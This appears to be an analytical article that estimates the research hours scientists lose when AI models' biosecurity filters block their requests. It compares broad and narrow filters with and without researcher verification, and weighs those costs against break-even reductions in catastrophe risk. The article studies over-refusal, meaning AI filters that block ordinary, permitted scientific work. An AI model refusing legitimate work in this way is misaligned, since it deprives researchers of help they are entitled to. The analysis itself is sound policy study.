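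In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would store the data it needs for detecting misuse in cloud systems that the customer controls. It planned to introduce this in phases from later in the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention. Customer-controlled storage answers much of the worry about a company accumulating other people's research, but somebody still has to examine suspicious exchanges. If a laboratory sends 10,000 requests and the monitor flags 1%, reviewers might read 100 of them, and those are likely to come from the laboratory's most sensitive projects.

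Data protection also varies by customer type. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on enterprise customers' data, but its enterprise privacy arrangements don't automatically apply to the academic plan. Approval for GPT-Rosalind doesn't by itself switch off data retention either. A university group may therefore reveal more than a pharmaceutical company doing the same research, or spend extra time negotiating equivalent terms.

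### Credentials and intent

The users in the five cases from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report were scientists doing research that could have supported biological weapons, so checking that applicants are scientists would not have kept them out. That check also would not have stopped the Army researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

The five cases don't show how common misuse is. Some of the research may have had a legitimate purpose, since work that could support a weapon could often support a vaccine too, and other misusers may have gone unnoticed. The number of scientists who used Claude without causing concern is also missing, so no one can calculate a rate.

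States are the hardest problem for credential checks, because a government with a weapons programme can supply a real laboratory, genuine employment records and an official letter of support. Its scientists might pass more easily than an honest freelancer. Project reviews could catch some of them, but only if their applications describe the real project.

Vetting still helps with less capable attackers, and it attaches a name to each account, which makes investigation easier. Suppose 20,000 people apply and two intend harm. If the check rejects half of the harmful applicants and 10% of the honest ones, it stops one attacker, turns away about 2,000 honest scientists and admits about 18,000. Denying everyone access would stop both attackers but turn away all 19,998 honest applicants. The attacker who passed the check would still face the filter on weapons questions and account monitoring, though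 neither is certain to work against a skilled attacker.

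## Putting the estimate together: a worked comparison of access policies

A company that wants to reduce the time biologists lose to its restrictions can narrow its filter, verify more researchers, or do both. The cost formula measures the effect of each choice in hours, which makes them directly comparable. The example below applies the formula to one invented group of scientists. Every input is an assumption, and anyone making a real estimate should replace as many as possible with measurements.

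| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Scientists | 10,000 |
| Requests per scientist | 50 a month |
| Working time per scientist | 1,800 hours a year |
| Share of requests the broad filter blocks | 40% |
| Share of requests the narrow filter blocks | 6% |
| Share of blocked requests with a substitute | 80% |
| Time lost with a substitute | 10 minutes |
| Time lost without a substitute | 2 hours |
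| Share of scientists with verified access | 60% |
| Share of verified scientists' requests blocked | 1% |
| Time per application | 6 hours |

The narrow filter blocks 85% fewer requests than the broad one. Anthropic reported the same reduction in its own tests of the August 2026 filter, but the 40% and 6% figures are invented.

### Four policies for the same scientists

The scientists send 6 million requests a year (10,000 × 50 × 12). They lose an average of 32 minutes per blocked request (80% × 10 minutes + 20% × 120 minutes). The broad filter blocks 2.4 million requests a year, so they lose 1.28 million hours.

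With the narrow filter and verification, 6,000 scientists send 3.6 million requests and have 1% of them blocked. The other 4,000 send 2.4 million and have 6% blocked. That makes 180,000 blocked requests, or 96,000 hours, and the 6,000 applications take another 36,000 hours.

| Policy | Blocked requests | Total hours lost | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad filter | 2,400,000 | 1,280,000 | 7.1% |
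| Broad filter with verification | 996,000 | 567,200 | 3.2% |
| Narrow filter | 360,000 | 192,000 | 1.1% |
| Narrow filter with verification | 180,000 | 132,000 | 0.7% |

Narrowing the filter saves more hours than adding verification does. Adding verification to the broad filter would save as many hours as narrowing it only if about 92% of the scientists had verified access. If the narrow filter blocks only what the rules forbid, all 192,000 hours lost under it are policy cost, and the other 1,088,000 hours lost under the broad filter are error cost.

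The totals leave out two smaller losses. If the company approves 79% of applicants, as the genetic-data committee did, scientists spend about 9,600 hours on applications that fail. If approval takes 38 days, they lose another 10,000 hours or so in the first year because the narrow filter still applies to them while they wait.

### When the remaining blocks have no substitute

The example assumes that 80% of blocked requests have a substitute under either filter, but the share is probably higher for the broad filter than for the narrow one. The broad filter blocks many easy questions that any other model will answer, while the narrow one mostly blocks questions on subjects such as virology and toxicology, which other companies' filters are likely to block too.

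Suppose the narrow filter's blocked requests all come from specialists in such subjects, so none of them has a substitute. Each block then means two hours lost instead of 32 minutes.

| Narrow filter | 80% have a substitute | None has a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Without verification | 192,000 hours | 720,000 hours |
| With verification | 132,000 hours | 396,000 hours |
| Net saving from verification | 60,000 hours | 324,000 hours |

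Verification spares each approved scientist an average of 30 blocks a year. Avoiding those blocks saves 16 hours if most of the blocked help has a substitute and 60 hours if none does. The application takes six hours, so verification saves time in both cases. If it took 38 hours, as in the slow case for AI access, verification would waste 132,000 hours in total if most of the blocked help had a substitute and save 132,000 if none did. An estimator who is wrong about substitutes could therefore recommend a programme that wastes time or reject one that saves it.

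The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since specialists can sometimes use an open-weight model instead. If they had a substitute for 40% of the requests the narrow filter blocks, verification would save 192,000 hours.

The result also depends on which scientists get verified. Suppose all of the narrow filter's blocks fall on 1,000 specialists. The filter then blocks 60% of their requests, and each specialist loses 720 hours a year, or 40% of their working time, although the average loss across all 10,000 scientists is only 4%. Suppose also that verification cuts a specialist's block rate from 60% to 10%. The company still verifies 6,000 people in each row below.

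| Specialists among the 6,000 verified | Total hours lost |
|---|---|
| None | 756,000 |
| 600 | 396,000 |
| All 1,000 | 156,000 |

If the programme approves no specialists, it makes the total worse, because 6,000 people have filled in forms to remove blocks that had never affected them. A company could report the same number of approvals in all three cases.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time for the narrow filter with verification, which causes a loss of 132,000 hours in the main example. The inputs are listed by how much they change the total, starting with the largest change. The ranges are also assumptions, and a wider range would move an input up the list.

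| Input and range | Total hours lost | Net hours saved by verification |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per month: 10 to 200 | 55,200 to 420,000 | −16,800 to 348,000 |
| Share with a substitute: 95% to 0% | 82,500 to 396,000 | 10,500 to 324,000 |
| Time lost without a substitute: 1 to 8 hours | 96,000 to 348,000 | 24,000 to 276,000 |
| Share blocked by the narrow filter: 2% to 20% | 80,800 to 311,200 | −16,800 to 328,800 |
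| Time per application: 0.5 to 38 hours | 99,000 to 324,000 | 93,000 to −132,000 |
| Share blocked for verified users: 0% to 5% | 112,800 to 208,800 | 79,200 to −16,800 |
| Share of scientists verified: 90% to 20% | 102,000 to 172,000 | 90,000 to 20,000 |
| Time lost with a substitute: 5 to 30 minutes | 120,000 to 180,000 | 48,000 to 108,000 |

The number of requests comes first partly because people count requests differently. Participants in the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues sent 23 prompts a day, or about 460 over 20 working days. Using 460 as the number of requests would raise the total to 919,200 hours. But many of those prompts were presumably follow-ups within the same job, so blocking one would rarely delay the user by 32 minutes.

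Doubling the number of scientists doubles the total for every policy but doesn't change their ranking. The time each application takes matters more to the choice of policy, because verification stops saving time once an application takes more than 16 hours.

Varying one input at a time understates the uncertainty because the inputs are multiplied together. If no blocked request has a substitute and each takes eight hours by hand, the total is 1,476,000 hours, far more than either change produces alone. An estimator with money for only one study should probably follow up on specialists' blocked requests, which would measure both inputs.

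### Evidence on uplift

Whether a filter is worth these hours depends on how much harm it prevents. That depends on uplift, the ability a person gains from a model beyond what other available sources give.

The best public evidence is still the 2025 trial, in which about 6% of novices completed the core tasks whether or not they had AI. This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because success rates were far below the 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without that Hong and colleagues had planned for. At such low rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, similarly concludes that a large effect is unlikely but that measuring its size would take a larger sample.

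The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the trial recorded. The exception was the last step of a DNA-cloning task, in which participants had to pick the right DNA fragments from a set of 17 and join them. Researchers at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and their reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), helps to explain why this task went badly.

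The original data recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task. Many had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones, so their failures were not necessarily due to poor laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked in their final attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29).

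The models had often given bad advice about the design. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable design and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right fragments may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The 41% also covers only people with AI, so it doesn't measure uplift.

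*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience gives the public only weak protection, because a beginner can learn basic laboratory techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, although diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. In the trial, about 94% of participants failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, which is some evidence against this view. But the reanalysis suggests that some of them failed because they lacked good advice, which newer models can supply.

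The trial has other limitations. Participants worked in a stocked laboratory on separate, simplified tasks, while an attacker would have to obtain materials and carry out the whole process. They were novices, whereas Anthropic also worries about well-resourced attackers. The five cases Gounder describes involved trained scientists, but they don't show how much Claude helped.

Even a precise measure of uplift would give only an upper limit on the harm a filter prevents, because attackers have substitutes too.

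### The break-even calculation

One way around these gaps is to ask how much a filter would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid (1997), in *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack*, treated preparedness as a kind of insurance. The fair premium is the reduction in the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss that it would avoid. Rearranged, this gives:

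required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ loss from one catastrophe

The broad filter loses 1,088,000 more hours a year than the narrow one. At an assumed $100 an hour, those hours are worth about $109 million. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the broad filter is worth using if it lowers the yearly chance of one by at least 0.011 percentage points (about 1 in 9,000) more than the narrow filter does.

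| Change to the assumptions | Extra yearly cost of the broad filter | Required cut in yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $109 million | 1 in 9,000 |
| Verification with both filters | $44 million | 1 in 23,000 |
| Narrow filter's blocks have no substitute | $56 million | 1 in 18,000 |
| An hour of research is worth $500 | $544 million | 1 in 1,800 |
| 100,000 scientists | $1.09 billion | 1 in 900 |
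| Catastrophe costs $26.2 billion | $109 million | 1 in 240 |
| Catastrophe costs $21 trillion | $109 million | 1 in 190,000 |

In the third row, 80% of all the broad filter's blocks still have a substitute, so only the hours lost to the narrow filter rise, and the gap between the two filters shrinks. The number of scientists made no difference to the ranking by hours, but it now has a large effect, because ten times as many scientists lose ten times as many hours while the harm from a catastrophe stays the same.

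The $26.2 billion is Kaufmann and colleagues' estimate of the cost of an anthrax attack that exposes 100,000 people in a suburb. It is in 1990s dollars and values each death at the person's lost earnings, so it would be much higher by current methods. The $21 trillion comes from a risk model in Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). The model's central case is an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or $8.3 million each.

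Forecasts give some idea of whether a cut of 1 in 9,000 is plausible. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3% before respondents learned the results of the wet-lab trial and 0.2% afterwards. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

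If the yearly risk is 0.2%, the broad filter has to remove about 5% of it to break even. At 0.7%, removing 1.6% is enough. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or lower. If they are right, the broad filter wouldn't break even if it prevented every such outbreak. Another quarter put the risk at 1% or higher, in which case the filter would have to remove about 1% of it or less.

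Other forecasts suggest that safeguards could matter a great deal if AI became much more helpful to beginners. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure dropped to 0.4% with protection against jailbreaks, a ban on releasing the weights of the most advanced models, and compulsory screening of DNA orders. A cut of 1 in 9,000 is about one-eightieth of that reduction. However, one company's choice between two filters would do much less than those measures, which would cover the whole industry and which the experts compared with having no safeguards.

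The most important unknown here is how much extra protection a broad filter gives. It may be little, since loosening the filter on Opus 5.5 barely changed how often the model refused SecureBio's hazardous prompts. But those prompts looked dangerous, and a broad filter is mainly meant to catch dangerous requests that look harmless. To measure the extra protection, testers would have to try disguised requests against both the broad filter and the looser one.

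### Objections to the calculation

Many people doubt that anyone can estimate such small probabilities. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports a forecasting tournament in which the median biorisk expert put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%. Righetti asked 11 reviewers to check the risk model and found that some of their ranges did not overlap. Forecasters have also both overestimated and underestimated AI. The median virologist surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 40% of the trial's AI group to succeed, which was too high. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found that an OpenAI model had already matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test, which most forecasters had not expected until after 2030.

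One reply is that a company has to choose a filter anyway. If it chooses the broad one at a cost of $109 million a year, it is acting as though the reduction in risk is worth at least that much. The calculation lets others see and dispute this judgement. The company also only has to judge whether the reduction is above or below 1 in 9,000, which is easier than estimating an exact probability. This reply works when most plausible estimates fall on the same side of that threshold, but here they fall on both sides, so the calculation can't settle the choice.

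The other main objection is that people also die when research that would have led to cures is lost. The broad filter's extra hours equal about 600 scientists' working time each year, and their wage of $100 an hour may be far below the value of what they would have found. At that wage, the hours are worth $109 million, which is equivalent to 13 deaths at $8.3 million a life. If the lost research would instead have saved 1,000 lives a year, the broad filter would have to prevent as many deaths to break even. A $1 trillion catastrophe is equivalent to about 120,000 deaths, so the filter would have to cut the yearly chance of one by 1 in 120, or about 0.8 percentage points, which is more than the entire 0.2% risk in the median forecast.

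Defenders of the broad filter can reply that few research hours lead to a cure. Many of the extra blocks would delay a scientist by ten minutes on a routine question, and if a block does prevent a discovery, another laboratory may make it a little later. A catastrophe could also do much more than $1 trillion in damage. A 0.2% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people means 5,000 expected deaths a year, so removing a fifth of that risk would offset the 1,000 lives lost.

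Because of this objection, an estimator should give a second break-even figure, in lives, and state how many deaths they attribute to the lost work. Both filters may also block the specialists most likely to produce treatments for dangerous infections. If so, narrowing the filter won't help them, but verified access might.

### A checklist for judging an estimate

1. **Comparison.** What does the estimate assume scientists would have used without the restriction?
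2. **Block rate.** Does it come from the work of the scientists in the estimate, or from test prompts or an average over all of a company's users?
3. **Units.** Does a "request" mean the same thing throughout? Multiplying a count of single prompts by the time lost on a whole job inflates the total.
4. **Type of cost.** How much of the loss is error cost, and how much is policy cost?
5. **Substitutes.** Did the estimator check substitutes for the requests that this filter blocks? A figure from a broad filter probably won't hold for a narrow one.
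6. **Distribution.** Who loses the time? In the example, an average loss of 4% could mean a loss of 40% for one scientist in ten.
7. **Verification.** Does the estimate include failed applications, waiting time and people who never apply? Check how many of the approved users were meeting blocks in the first place.
8. **Evidence.** Which inputs did someone measure, when, and who paid for the work? Treat a guess as a guess even if it has a decimal point.
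9. **Sensitivity.** Does the recommended policy still come out ahead when two of the most influential inputs change together?
10. **Omissions.** What does the estimate say about abandoned projects, rare breakthroughs and people who changed topic?
11. **Risk reduction.** Is the benefit measured against the next-best filter? Comparing a broad filter with no filter gives it credit for protection that a narrow one would also provide.
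12. **Break-even figure.** How many scientists, what value for an hour and what size of catastrophe does it assume? Changing any of these tenfold changes the answer tenfold.
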